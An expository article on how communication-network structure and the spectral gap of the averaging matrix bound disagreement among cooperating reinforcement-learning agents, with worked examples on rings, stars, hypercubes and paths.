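# How network connectivity and the spectral gap of the averaging matrix bound disagreement among cooperating learning agents

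## What do cooperating learners average, and what is their disagreement?

In cooperative multi-agent learning, a group of learners, or agents, pursues a shared goal while each sees only part of the evidence. The agents might be sensors tracking a drone, warehouses that ship stock to one another, or controllers for the rooms of a building. A central computer could gather all the evidence and learn for everyone, but often none exists or it costs too much to install. Where there is one, it becomes a bottleneck for messages and a target for attack. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives these reasons for having agents learn by exchanging messages with their neighbours instead.

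In their setting, K agents are the nodes of a communication graph, and an edge joins two agents that can exchange messages. Each agent earns its own reward, which the others never see. The team's goal is to maximize the average of all K rewards over time, but no agent ever observes that average.

In every round, each agent averages its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned so far, with those of its neighbours. While the agents are still learning, this never quite makes their parameters equal, and the remaining difference is their disagreement. The network affects the size of this disagreement mostly through the spectral gap, a number computed from the matrix of averaging weights.

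### What each agent learns

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action given what the agent observes, and its parameters determine those probabilities.

A value function gives the discounted sum of rewards that a team can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps to its current policies. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below one, so later rewards count for less. For a cooperating team, each reward in the sum is the average over all K agents. Each agent has a critic, which is its learned estimate of the value function, and an actor, which is its policy and has separate parameters.

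Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the critic without waiting for the final outcome. Suppose an agent values its current state at 10. It acts, receives a reward of 2, and lands in a state that it also values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate of the first state's value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which deserves some trust because it includes a real reward. The difference of 1 between the new and old estimates is the TD error. The agent adjusts its parameters to raise the old estimate, by an amount proportional to the error and to a step size α.

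Policy gradient methods train the actor. The agent estimates how much better its action was than the average action in that state (the action's advantage) and shifts its policy parameters to make good actions more probable. Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, write each agent's part of the team's gradient as a product of two factors. One involves only that agent's own policy, which it knows. The other is the advantage for the whole team, and the agents have to communicate because it depends on everyone's rewards.

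### The two-step update

Write xₖ for the parameters that agent k shares with its neighbours. One round of cooperative learning has two steps:

1. **Learning:** agent k computes an update direction gₖ from its own data and moves to zₖ = xₖ + α gₖ. For a critic, gₖ is the TD error times the gradient of the value estimate.
2. **Averaging:** agent k replaces its parameters by a weighted average over its neighbourhood, xₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ zₗ.

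The weight wₖₗ is the share that agent k gives to agent l, and wₖₖ is the share it keeps for itself. If two agents cannot communicate, the weight between them is zero. The K × K table of these weights is the mixing matrix W, also called the consensus, gossip or combination matrix. Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, use this form to learn the value of fixed policies for a team. The networked actor-critic of Zhang and colleagues, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lays out step by step, updates its critics in the same form. There each agent measures its rewards against their running average, because the goal is undiscounted long-run average reward.

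*Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) lists two alternatives to this order. Agents can average first and then learn from the averaged parameters, or they can average the old parameters and add a gradient that each computed at its own old parameters. In the second version, each agent starts from one point but measures its gradient at another. According to *Exact Diffusion for Distributed Optimization and Learning* (Yuan, Ying and colleagues, 2017), this mismatch narrows the range of step sizes at which learning stays stable.

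If W is the identity matrix, every agent keeps its own parameters and learns alone. If W is J, the matrix whose entries are all 1/K, all agents end each round with the same parameters, and *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) treats that case as effectively centralised learning. Real networks lie between these two extremes, because J requires every agent to hear from every other.

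### Centroid, disagreement and doubly stochastic weights

The network centroid is the average of all the agents' parameters at a given moment, x̄ = (1/K) Σₖ xₖ. No agent computes it, but it is useful for analysis because it splits the team's error into the centroid's distance from the right answer and the agents' distances from the centroid. *Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2022) divides the critics' error this way. Agents can agree perfectly on a bad estimate, so low disagreement does not guarantee an accurate centroid.

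The second part, disagreement, is the distance ‖xₖ − x̄‖ averaged over agents. Some papers use the plain mean of these distances, and others use the root mean square. The root mean square is never smaller than the plain mean, so an upper bound on it also bounds the plain mean.

For the centroid to be useful, averaging had better not move it. That is what double stochasticity ensures. A matrix is doubly stochastic if its entries are nonnegative and every row and every column sums to one. The two conditions do different jobs. Rows that sum to one make each agent's result a true average, so agents that already agree stay put. Columns that sum to one mean that each agent's parameters enter the network's total with a combined weight of exactly one. The centroid after averaging is then

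(1/K) Σₖ Σₗ wₖₗ zₗ = (1/K) Σₗ (Σₖ wₖₗ) zₗ = (1/K) Σₗ zₗ,

which is the centroid before averaging. The bracket in the middle is a column sum, and it equals one.

So only the learning step moves the centroid, by α times the mean of the agents' updates. A central learner with all the data would do almost the same thing, but each agent computes its update at its own parameters rather than at the centroid. This difference hardly matters when the agents' parameters are close together. When they are far apart, the average update can point in a direction a central learner would never take, which is why researchers want to bound disagreement.

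Double stochasticity alone does not bring the agents' values closer together. Chen and colleagues give the example of two agents who swap values each round. The rows and columns of W all sum to one and the mean stays fixed, but the gap between the two values never shrinks. Excluding such cases requires a condition on the eigenvalues of W.

### Four agents in a ring

In a small example, four agents form a ring, and each gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. Each agent holds a single number, and the example omits the learning step. The numbers are 8, 0, 4 and 0, with mean 3.

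| Agent | Before | Distance from mean | Average | After | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +5 | (8 + 0 + 0)/3 | 2.67 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | (0 + 8 + 4)/3 | 4 | +1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | (4 + 0 + 0)/3 | 1.33 | −1.67 |
| 4 | 0 | −3 | (0 + 4 + 8)/3 | 4 | +1 |

The new numbers still add up to 12, so the mean is still 3. Their root-mean-square distance from the mean fell from √11 (about 3.32) to √11/3 (about 1.11), exactly one third of its previous value.

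The last column shows why. Distances from the mean always add up to zero, so the three distances that agent 1 averages (its own, agent 2's and agent 4's) add up to minus the distance of agent 3, the one agent it does not average with. Agent 1's new distance is therefore minus one third of agent 3's old distance. The same is true of every other agent, so the factor of one third holds for any starting numbers on this ring. It is also, not by coincidence, the largest absolute eigenvalue of this W apart from the eigenvalue 1.

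Agent 3 moved from 1 away from the mean to 1.67 away, because both its neighbours were at 0. The contraction holds for the team as a whole, but an individual agent may move further from the mean in any single round.

Without learning, five rounds of averaging would shrink the distance to about 0.014. With learning, each agent also follows its own data at every round, which moves the agents apart. Disagreement settles roughly where this effect balances the contraction from averaging.

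### Finding valid weights locally

Weights of 1/3 worked because every agent in the ring has the same number of neighbours. In an irregular network, agents need a rule, and preferably one that works without a map of the whole graph. The usual answer is the Metropolis rule, which Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, adapted from a well-known algorithm for random sampling. If agent k has dₖ neighbours, not counting itself, then

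wₖₗ = 1 / (1 + max(dₖ, dₗ)) for neighbours k and l,

and each agent keeps whatever weight is left over for itself. On the ring this gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, as before.

To apply the rule, each agent counts its neighbours in one round of messages and sends them the count in a second, without needing to know K. The formula is symmetric in k and l, so W is symmetric, and since each row of W sums to one, each column does too. Xiao and colleagues also proved that the agents still converge to the true average when links come and go, as long as the graphs that keep recurring form a connected graph when combined.

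A simpler rule is for each agent to take the plain average over itself and its neighbours. Agents then don't need to exchange link counts, which Yuan and colleagues regard as a gain for privacy. They also report that the rule speeds up convergence when neighbours differ drastically in how many links they have. But it does not preserve the mean.

### What the wrong weights do

The same four agents can be rearranged as a star, with agent 1, holding 8, as the hub and the other three, holding 0, 4 and 0, connected only to it. Under plain neighbourhood averaging, the hub computes (8 + 0 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3, while the outer agents average their own value with the hub's and get 4, 6 and 4. The mean rises from 3 to 4.25. With further rounds, the agents come to agree on 4 instead of the original mean of 3.

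The number 4 is a weighted average of the starting values. Under this rule, each agent's influence is proportional to the size of its neighbourhood, counting the agent itself (*Distributed Detection over Adaptive Networks*, 2016). The hub's neighbourhood has four members and each outer agent's has two, so the influences are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 4. The Metropolis rule on the same star gives every link a weight of 1/4. After one round the values are 3, 2, 5 and 2, and the mean is still 3.

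In learning, the distortion persists beyond the first few rounds. Morral, Bianchi and Fort (2014), in *Success and Failure of Adaptation-Diffusion Algorithms for Consensus in Multi-Agent Networks*, studied the two-step update with step sizes that shrink over time and averaging matrices whose rows sum to one but whose columns need not. Under their conditions the agents reach agreement with probability one, but they end up at a stationary point of the sum of their costs weighted by each agent's influence, instead of the unweighted sum they were meant to minimise. Suppose each agent's cost is its squared distance from a private target, and the targets are 8, 0, 4 and 0. On the star with plain averaging, the agents all settle at 4, while the unweighted sum is minimised at 3.

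Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the team wanted. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013) points out that each such limit is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other choice lowers one agent's cost without raising another's. Different weights lead to different points on that trade-off. A designer can choose weights that make the hub count double, but one who wants the plain average reward and chooses weights carelessly will get a different goal. The agents will still agree closely, so their agreement won't reveal the mistake.

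Morral and colleagues also identified cases where uneven weights do no harm:

- If the agents' costs are strictly convex and all have the same minimum, any weighting leads there.
- If the weights are random from round to round, it is enough for the columns to sum to one on average. An agent can then wake up at random and broadcast to its neighbours without waiting for a reply, provided all agents wake equally often.
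- If the influences are known and none is zero, each agent can divide its step size by its own influence, which cancels the skew exactly.

The last remedy requires each agent to know something about the whole network, whereas the Metropolis rule does not.

### Values, policies and beliefs

The parameters xₖ can stand for different things, and what the agents average makes a difference to what agreement is good for.

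Agents most often average value estimates. In Zhang and colleagues' method, agents average their critics but not their actors. This suits teams whose members have different jobs, because they should agree on how well the team is doing but have no reason to act alike. Averaging critic parameters assumes that the critics are comparable, which holds here because every agent sees the full state and all the actions, and only rewards are private. Varela and colleagues argue that averaging parameters no longer yields a team value when each agent sees only its own observations or when the critics are nonlinear. Their agents instead average the numerical targets that the critics learn from, over several rounds of messages after each training episode. With zero rounds the agents are independent learners, and more rounds bring them closer to full cooperation.

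Agents can also average policies. In *Fully Distributed Actor-Critic Architecture for Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Valcarcel Macua, Davies and colleagues, 2021), agents average both actor and critic. Each agent practises its own variant of a task, such as swinging up a pole of a particular length and mass, and the aim is one policy that does well on average across all the variants. Agreement between policies is therefore the goal, though it would be a mistake in a team whose members need different policies.

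The third possibility arises when the state of the world is hidden. Each agent then keeps a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises it with each noisy observation. Kayaalp and colleagues have agents average their value parameters arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically. To average beliefs, agents multiply their probabilities for each state together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescale the results to sum to one. If two agents have equal weights, and one is 90% sure of state A while the other is undecided at 50%, the geometric average puts A at 75%, compared with 70% for the arithmetic average.

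The geometric average suits beliefs because Bayes' rule multiplies independent pieces of evidence, so logarithms of probabilities add, and a geometric average is an ordinary average of logarithms. W then acts on the logarithms much as it acts on parameters. Averaging K pieces of evidence counts each at only 1/K of its strength, so the agents compensate by raising the likelihood of each observation to a power β before they share. With β = K, a fully connected network and all weights equal to 1/K, every agent's belief matches the one a central computer would form.

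### Who talks to whom, and who affects whom

The communication graph shows who can exchange messages, but not who influences whom in the task. *Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Induced Local Value-Functions* (Jing, Bai and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this graph from three others, which show whose state affects whose, who observes whom, and whose behaviour affects whose reward.

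Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the three graphs with a heated building. Heat passes through walls, so each room's temperature depends on the rooms next to it. Each controller may measure only its own room and earn its reward only for keeping that room comfortable. In that case, the first graph has an edge for every shared wall, and the other two have no edges between rooms. The communication links between controllers are separate from these graphs, so rewiring them changes W without affecting how heat flows, and thickening a wall doesn't change W.

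The graph of which agents communicate can differ arbitrarily from the graph of which agents affect one another. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues' agents each practise in their own copy of the environment, so none affects any other, yet they exchange parameters constantly. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, any agent's action may change the state for everyone, while an agent may have only a couple of neighbours to communicate with. The mixing matrix has the same form in both settings, and the λ in the disagreement bounds depends only on that matrix. The task affects disagreement through the learning step, where it determines how much the agents' updates differ.

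Some researchers use the structure of the task to reduce averaging. Jing and colleagues argue that agreement across a large network can take a long time and that many agents are irrelevant to one another's decisions. They use the task graphs to work out which agents matter to which, and let agents seek agreement only within those groups. How much this reduces averaging depends on the task. In the heated building, a room's temperature one step ahead depends on the adjoining rooms, and two steps ahead it also depends on the rooms adjoining those. Over a long enough horizon, an agent's value can depend on the whole connected building, even though its reward concerns a single room. For such cases, Syed and Bai leave out the distant agents, which makes the method approximate. In their experiments with many agents, this truncated version converged faster than the exact one.

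## Why does the second-largest eigenvalue set the speed of agreement?

Without the learning step, a round of cooperation is only averaging. Suppose each of the K agents holds a single number, and let x be the column vector of these numbers. One round replaces x with Wx, so after t rounds the agents hold Wᵗx. If each agent instead holds a parameter vector, it is enough to follow one coordinate, because averaging treats every coordinate separately and in the same way.

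On the four-agent ring with weights of 1/3, each round cut disagreement to exactly a third of its previous value. This factor varies between networks, and the eigenvalues of W determine it.

### Patterns that averaging only rescales

A pattern assigns a number to each agent. Averaging changes the shape of most patterns but only rescales a few, which are the eigenvectors of W. An eigenvector v satisfies Wv = μv, where the number μ is its eigenvalue.

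Full agreement is always one of them. If every agent holds the same number, averaging changes nothing, so the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1. The ring has three more:

| Pattern | After one round | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1/3, 0, −1/3, 0) | 1/3 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (0, 1/3, 0, −1/3) | 1/3 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3) | −1/3 |

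The entries of the last three patterns add up to zero, so each pattern represents only disagreement around the mean. Any four numbers can be written as a weighted sum of the four patterns. For example, the starting values 8, 0, 4 and 0 are 3 times the agreement pattern, plus 2 times (1, 0, −1, 0), plus 3 times (1, −1, 1, −1). A round of averaging leaves the first weight at 3, shrinks the second from 2 to 2/3, and changes the third from 3 to −1.

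This also explains why agent 3 moved away from the mean in the first round. Its distance of +1 was the sum of −2 and +3, which partly cancelled. After the round, the two parts were −2/3 and −1, which have the same sign and add up to −1.67.

On this ring every form of disagreement shrinks to a third of its size each round, which is why the factor was the same for any starting numbers. Usually the factor depends on the form of disagreement. In a star with agent 1 as the hub and Metropolis weights of 1/4 on its three links, the pattern (3, −1, −1, −1), in which the hub differs from all the others, has eigenvalue 0 and vanishes in a single round. Differences among the outer agents, such as (0, 1, −1, 0), have eigenvalue 3/4 because those agents exchange information only through the hub.

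Starting again from 8, 0, 4 and 0, the root-mean-square distance from the mean on the star falls from 3.32 to 1.22 in the first round, because the hub's part of the disagreement disappears. It then falls by exactly a quarter per round, reaching 0.39 after five rounds, compared with 0.014 on the ring. From any starting mixture, the patterns with small eigenvalues die out first, leaving the slowest one, whose eigenvalue in absolute value is the mixing rate λ.

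### The proof for symmetric weights

When W is symmetric, it has K eigenvectors v₁, …, v_K of length one, all at right angles to one another, with real eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_K. Let v₁ be the agreement pattern, with every entry 1/√K and μ₁ = 1. Any column x of K numbers can then be written as x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_K v_K.

The term c₁v₁ puts every agent at the mean. The other terms add up to the agents' distances from the mean, and because the eigenvectors are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the sum of the squared distances as

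c₂² + c₃² + … + c_K².

A round of averaging multiplies each cᵢ by μᵢ and leaves the mean alone. The new sum of squares is

μ₂²c₂² + μ₃²c₃² + … + μ_K²c_K² ≤ λ² (c₂² + c₃² + … + c_K²),

since no μᵢ in the sum is larger than λ in absolute value. One round therefore cuts the root-mean-square distance to at most λ times its previous value. If the agents happen to start in the slowest pattern, the two sides are equal, so no smaller factor would work for every start.

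In matrix form, the same fact is ‖W − J‖ = λ. Multiplying by J replaces every agent's number with the mean, which keeps c₁v₁ and removes the other components. So W − J has the same eigenvectors as W, with eigenvalue 0 for agreement and μ₂, …, μ_K for the others. Because W − J is symmetric, its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, equals its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is λ.

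For several rounds, use WJ = J, which holds because the rows of W sum to one, and JW = J, which holds because the columns do. Also JJ = J, since averaging an average changes nothing. Then

(Wᵗ − J)(W − J) = Wᵗ⁺¹ − WᵗJ − JW + JJ = Wᵗ⁺¹ − J − J + J = Wᵗ⁺¹ − J.

Repeating the step from t = 1 gives Wᵗ − J = (W − J)ᵗ, so ‖Wᵗ − J‖ = λᵗ. Xiao and Boyd (2004), in *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging*, prove the first identity without assuming that W is symmetric, and we will need it for nonsymmetric W later.

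The entry in row k and column l of Wᵗ is the share of agent l's starting number in what agent k holds after t rounds. No entry of a matrix can exceed its norm, so every share is then within λᵗ of 1/K.

### How many rounds agreement takes

To cut disagreement by a factor F, the agents need λᵗ ≤ 1/F. Taking logarithms gives

t ≥ ln F / ln(1/λ).

When the spectral gap is small, ln(1/λ) is close to 1 − λ, and the number of rounds is roughly ln F/(1 − λ). The approximation always errs on the safe side, because ln(1/λ) is never smaller than 1 − λ. For a hundredfold reduction the two formulas give:

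| λ | Gap 1 − λ | ln 100 / ln(1/λ) | ln 100 / (1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (the ring) | 0.667 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.75 (the star) | 0.25 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 458.2 | 460.5 |

Researchers usually quote the gap, 1 − λ, because a small change in λ can mean a large change in speed. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 means about ten times as many rounds for the same reduction in disagreement. The choice of weights alone can change the gap a lot. Xiao and Boyd tried several weightings on one random network of 50 agents and 200 links. With the same weight on every link, set to one over the largest number of links at any agent, λ was 0.971, and disagreement took 34 rounds to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). With the best symmetric weights, λ was 0.902, and the same reduction took under 10 rounds.

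The formula bounds the distance for the worst starting values, and from other starting values the agents may end up closer to agreement. On the star, λ⁵ times the initial distance of 3.32 is 0.79, about twice the 0.39 that the agents actually reach, because the bound does not account for the part of the distance that vanished in the first round.

### Why the absolute value matters

Two agents that swap values each round never agree if they start with different values. Their mixing matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, with eigenvalues 1 for the pattern (1, 1) and −1 for the pattern (1, −1), so their disagreement changes sign each round but never shrinks. The speed of agreement therefore depends on the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, which here is 1. Ranking the eigenvalues without taking absolute values would give a second eigenvalue of −1 and wrongly suggest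 very fast agreement.

The same thing can happen in larger networks. If the agents on the ring give weight 1/2 to each neighbour's number and none to their own, then 8, 0, 4 and 0 become 0, 6, 0 and 6, then 6, 0, 6 and 0, and the values keep alternating. This happens because agents 1 and 3 use only the numbers of agents 2 and 4, and vice versa. Any graph that splits into two groups with links only between them (a bipartite graph) has an averaging matrix with the eigenvalue −1 when no agent gives weight to its own number.

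Xiao and Boyd caution that a weight of 1/max(dₖ, dₗ) on each link guarantees convergence only if the graph is not bipartite. The Metropolis rule avoids this problem because the extra 1 in its denominator ensures that agent k keeps a weight of at least 1/(1 + dₖ) on its own value.

Another remedy, which works for any symmetric W, is to replace W with (I + W)/2, where I is the identity matrix. Each agent then moves only halfway to the average it would have taken. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue μ becomes (1 + μ)/2, which cannot be negative. For the swapping agents, the eigenvalues become 1 and 0, and both agents reach their mean after one round.

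The remedy also moves positive eigenvalues closer to 1. If the slowest pattern has a positive eigenvalue, the remedy halves the gap. According to *Lecture 14*, from a University of Washington computer science course, this at most doubles the time. That is a good guide when the gap is small, but on the ring with weights of 1/3 the remedy raises λ from 1/3 to 2/3, and a hundredfold reduction in disagreement then takes 11.4 rounds instead of 4.2. The remedy makes sense only when W has an eigenvalue near −1.

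### When the mixing rate is below one

λ is less than 1 if the network is connected (information can pass from any agent to any other along the links) and at least one agent keeps part of its own number.

Suppose some pattern v satisfies Wv = μv with |μ| = 1, so that averaging never shrinks it. Let k be an agent whose entry vₖ is largest in absolute value. Then μvₖ is a weighted average of the entries of the agents that k listens to, none of which is larger than vₖ in absolute value. The average can be that large only if all those entries are equal, so every agent that k listens to has the entry μvₖ. These entries are also the largest in absolute value, so the same argument applies to each of those agents and, because the network is connected, eventually to every agent.

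An agent j that keeps part of its own number is one of the agents it listens to, so vⱼ = μvⱼ, and therefore μ = 1. All the entries of v are then equal, which means v is full agreement, so every other pattern must shrink.

The network must be connected to guarantee agreement. If it splits into two separate parts, a pattern that is constant within each part but differs between them has eigenvalue 1, so averaging never changes it. Agents do not strictly need to keep part of their own number when they average. For example, if three agents each average the other two's numbers, the averaging matrix has eigenvalues 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so they still reach agreement.

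A connected network is guaranteed to reach agreement exactly when its graph is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor above 1 (*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, 2017). One agent that keeps some of its own number when averaging is enough, because it forms a loop of length one. In a periodic network, the numbers oscillate from almost every starting point. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025) gives the same condition and a time to consensus of order 1/ln(1/λ).

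Whether agents agree depends only on which weights are positive, but how fast they agree also depends on the weights' values. This helps agents who know only their neighbours in the network. *Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits Can Outperform Centralized Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (Zhu, Mulle and colleagues, 2023) studies learners who repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs and average their payoff estimates using Metropolis weights. These learners know neither λ nor the size of the network. The analysis requires only λ < 1, which a connected graph ensures.

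### When the weights are not symmetric

If some links run one way, W can be doubly stochastic without being symmetric. Its eigenvectors need not be at right angles, and its eigenvalues may be complex, in which case λ is the second-largest modulus (the absolute value of a complex number) among them. The argument from Pythagoras' theorem no longer works, and two quantities that were equal for symmetric W can differ.

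Xiao and Boyd distinguish the worst factor over one round from the worst average factor per round over the long run. The one-round factor is ‖W − J‖, which equals the second-largest singular value of W. Call it σ; it is the square root of the second-largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The long-run factor is still λ. In general

λᵗ ≤ ‖Wᵗ − J‖ ≤ σᵗ,

and for symmetric W all three are equal.

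A small case shows how far apart they can be. Of three agents, let agent 1 copy agent 2, and let agents 2 and 3 each take the average of agents 1 and 3. Every row and column of the matrix sums to one. Its eigenvalues are 1, 0 and −1/2, so λ = 1/2, but σ = 1. Starting from 4, 1 and 4, with mean 3:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Root-mean-square distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.41 |
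| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.35 |

The first round doesn't reduce disagreement, since it only moves the odd number from agent 2 to agent 1. After that, disagreement halves every round, which is the rate given by λ. A bound based on σ would never guarantee any progress.

λ can also be misleading in early rounds. *General mixing time bounds for finite Markov chains* (Jerison, 2013) gives a doubly stochastic matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0 except for a single 1. With 100 agents in a row, agent i gives weight i/(i + 1) to the next agent and splits the rest equally among agents 1 to i, while the last agent weights everyone equally. Since λ = 0, the formula for the number of rounds would predict agreement almost at once. But after 50 rounds, agent 1 holds the plain average of the starting values of agents 1 to 51, with nothing from the other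 49, and exact agreement comes only at round 99.

Jerison proves a bound on the number of rounds that uses λ alone and does not require symmetry, but it has an extra factor of K, which this example shows cannot be dropped. For networks with one-way links, σ is therefore safer to use when it is below 1, particularly if learning adds new disagreement each round, so that one cannot rely on long-run decay. This problem does not arise with symmetric weights, which the Metropolis rule always produces.

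### Where the result comes from

The averaging model predates its use in machine learning. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks* traces it to the social psychologist French, who in 1956 had each member of a group repeatedly adopt the mean of the opinions displayed to them. French wanted to measure social power, the weight of a person's first opinion in the group's final one. He stated conditions for consensus without proof, and the mathematician Harary later corrected and proved them.

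DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, came to a more general model through statistics. Several experts each hold a probability distribution over the outcomes of an experiment and want to agree on one. An earlier proposal had found the common distribution as the equilibrium of a betting game, which meant solving an optimisation problem. DeGroot's experts instead repeatedly average their distributions, each using their own weights, and nobody needs to know what the whole group thinks. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2006), in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, credit DeGroot with the fixed-weight version of the algorithm.

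DeGroot's model is also a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If a token jumps from agent k to agent l with probability wₖₗ, row k of Wᵗ gives the token's chances of being at each agent after t jumps from k. The same row gives the share of each agent's starting number in agent k's number after t rounds. The agents agree when the token's chances of being at each agent no longer depend on where it started. With doubly stochastic weights, it ends up equally likely to be at any agent.

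Probability theorists had been studying how fast such chains forget their starting point, and their results carry over directly. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Jerison quotes a classical pair of limits, due to Aldous and to Diaconis and Stroock. With symmetric weights, bringing every row of Wᵗ within ε of equal shares takes at least

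(1/(1 − λ) − 1) · ln(1/2ε)

rounds and, up to rounding, at most

(½ ln K + ln(1/2ε)) / (1 − λ).

The term ½ ln K arises from requiring every agent's shares to be nearly equal in total, whereas the rounds formula requires only a given reduction in root-mean-square distance. For 1,000 agents and a gap of 0.01, it adds about 345 rounds. Either limit can be loose. For example, suppose agents have labels of n binary digits and each links to those whose labels differ from its own in one digit. A chain that stays put half the time then has lower and upper limits of order n and n², while the true figure is of order n ln n.

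*Geometric Bounds for Eigenvalues of Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Stroock, 1991) extended the theory with bounds on the gap based on features of the graph such as its diameter. *Eigenvalue Bounds on Convergence to Stationarity for Nonreversible Markov Chains* (Fill, 1991) extended it to chains that lack the symmetry of the classical case. Jerison credits Fill with the proof that λ never exceeds σ.

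In 2004, Xiao and Boyd asked which weights bring agents together fastest on a given network. For symmetric W, minimising λ is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. For general W, minimising σ is still convex, but minimising λ is not and is very hard. Their theorem doesn't require nonnegative weights, and the best weights often include negative ones. On one network of 8 agents, the optimum gave negative weights to the two middle agents' own numbers and to the link between them, which Xiao and Boyd say is far from obvious.

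Duchi, Agarwal and Wainwright (2011) later applied the spectral gap to learning in *Dual Averaging for Distributed Optimization*. They studied agents that minimise the average of their private cost functions while averaging with their neighbours. They split each agent's error into a part that a central learner would also have and a part due to the network, and used Markov chain theory to bound the network's part. The number of iterations their method needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ), apart from logarithmic factors.

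## Which networks have a large spectral gap?

The spectral gap depends on which agents are linked and how they weight those links. For regular layouts such as rings, a short calculation gives it exactly.

### The ring

Suppose K agents form a ring, and each gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. Let agent k start from the value cos(θk), where θ = 2πj/K for some whole number j, so that the values form a wave that rises and falls j times around the ring. After one round, agent k holds

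(1/3) [cos(θ(k−1)) + cos(θk) + cos(θ(k+1))] = (1/3 + (2/3) cos θ) cos(θk).

The wave keeps its shape and only changes in size, so it is an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1/3 + (2/3) cos θ. Sine waves have the same eigenvalues, and together the waves account for all K of them. The longest wave, with j = 1, shrinks most slowly. For four or more agents this gives

λ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2π/K).

With four agents the cosine is zero and λ is 1/3, as before. λ rises to 0.805 for 8 agents, 0.949 for 16 and 0.987 for 32. The corresponding gaps are 0.195, 0.051 and 0.013, so each doubling of the ring divides the gap by about four. For K agents the gap is exactly (4/3) sin²(π/K), or about 13.2/K² when the ring is large.

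When the agents' numbers form a long wave around a ring, each agent's two neighbours hold almost the same number as the agent, so averaging changes very little. Similarly, a token that jumps at random between neighbouring agents needs about K² jumps to cover a distance of K.

*Distributed Detection* (2014) gives the gap for the longest wave as 2(1 − ω) sin²(π/K), where ω is the share of its own number that each agent keeps. Agents that keep less therefore agree faster, until ω gets close to zero. On a ring with an even number of agents, the slowest pattern to die out is then the one that alternates between 1 and −1, which has eigenvalue 2ω − 1.

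### Sixteen agents, six networks

The table compares networks of 16 agents. The last column, λ/(1 − λ), is the most disagreement that can remain after averaging if every learning step adds one unit before the agents average. At most λ of each unit remains after one round of averaging, λ² after two, and so on, and the sum λ + λ² + λ³ + … equals λ/(1 − λ).

| Network | Links | λ | λ/(1 − λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
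| Complete graph, weights 1/16 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypercube or 4×4 torus, weights 1/5 | 32 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Star, Metropolis weights | 15 | 0.9375 | 15 |
| Ring, weights 1/3 | 16 | 0.949 | 18.7 |
| Two complete groups of 8 joined by one link, Metropolis weights | 57 | 0.977 | 43 |
| Path, Metropolis weights | 15 | 0.987 | 77 |

The hypercube gives each of the 16 agents a four-digit binary label and links agents whose labels differ in one digit. A torus is a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. With 16 agents, the two networks are the same. A path is a ring with one link removed, and removing that link changes the value in the last column by a factor of four. A path of 16 agents has exactly the same λ as a ring of 32.

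The number of links is a poor predictor of the spectral gap. The two joined groups have 57 links, almost twice as many as the hypercube, yet they have a smaller gap than a ring with 16 links.

### How the gap changes as networks grow

| Network | Gap for K agents | Gap for 1,024 agents | Rounds for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hypercube | 2/(1 + log₂ K) | 0.18 | 23 |
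| Good expander, 4 links per agent | about 0.11 for any large K | about 0.11 | about 41 |
| Square torus | about 7.9/K | 0.0077 | 597 |
| Star | 1/K | 0.00098 | 4,713 |
| Ring | about 13.2/K² | 0.000013 | 367,000 |
| Path | about 3.3/K² | 0.000003 | 1.5 million |

Expanders are sparse networks whose spectral gap stays above a fixed positive value as they grow. The gap of a hypercube of K agents shrinks slowly as K grows, and each agent needs log₂ K links.

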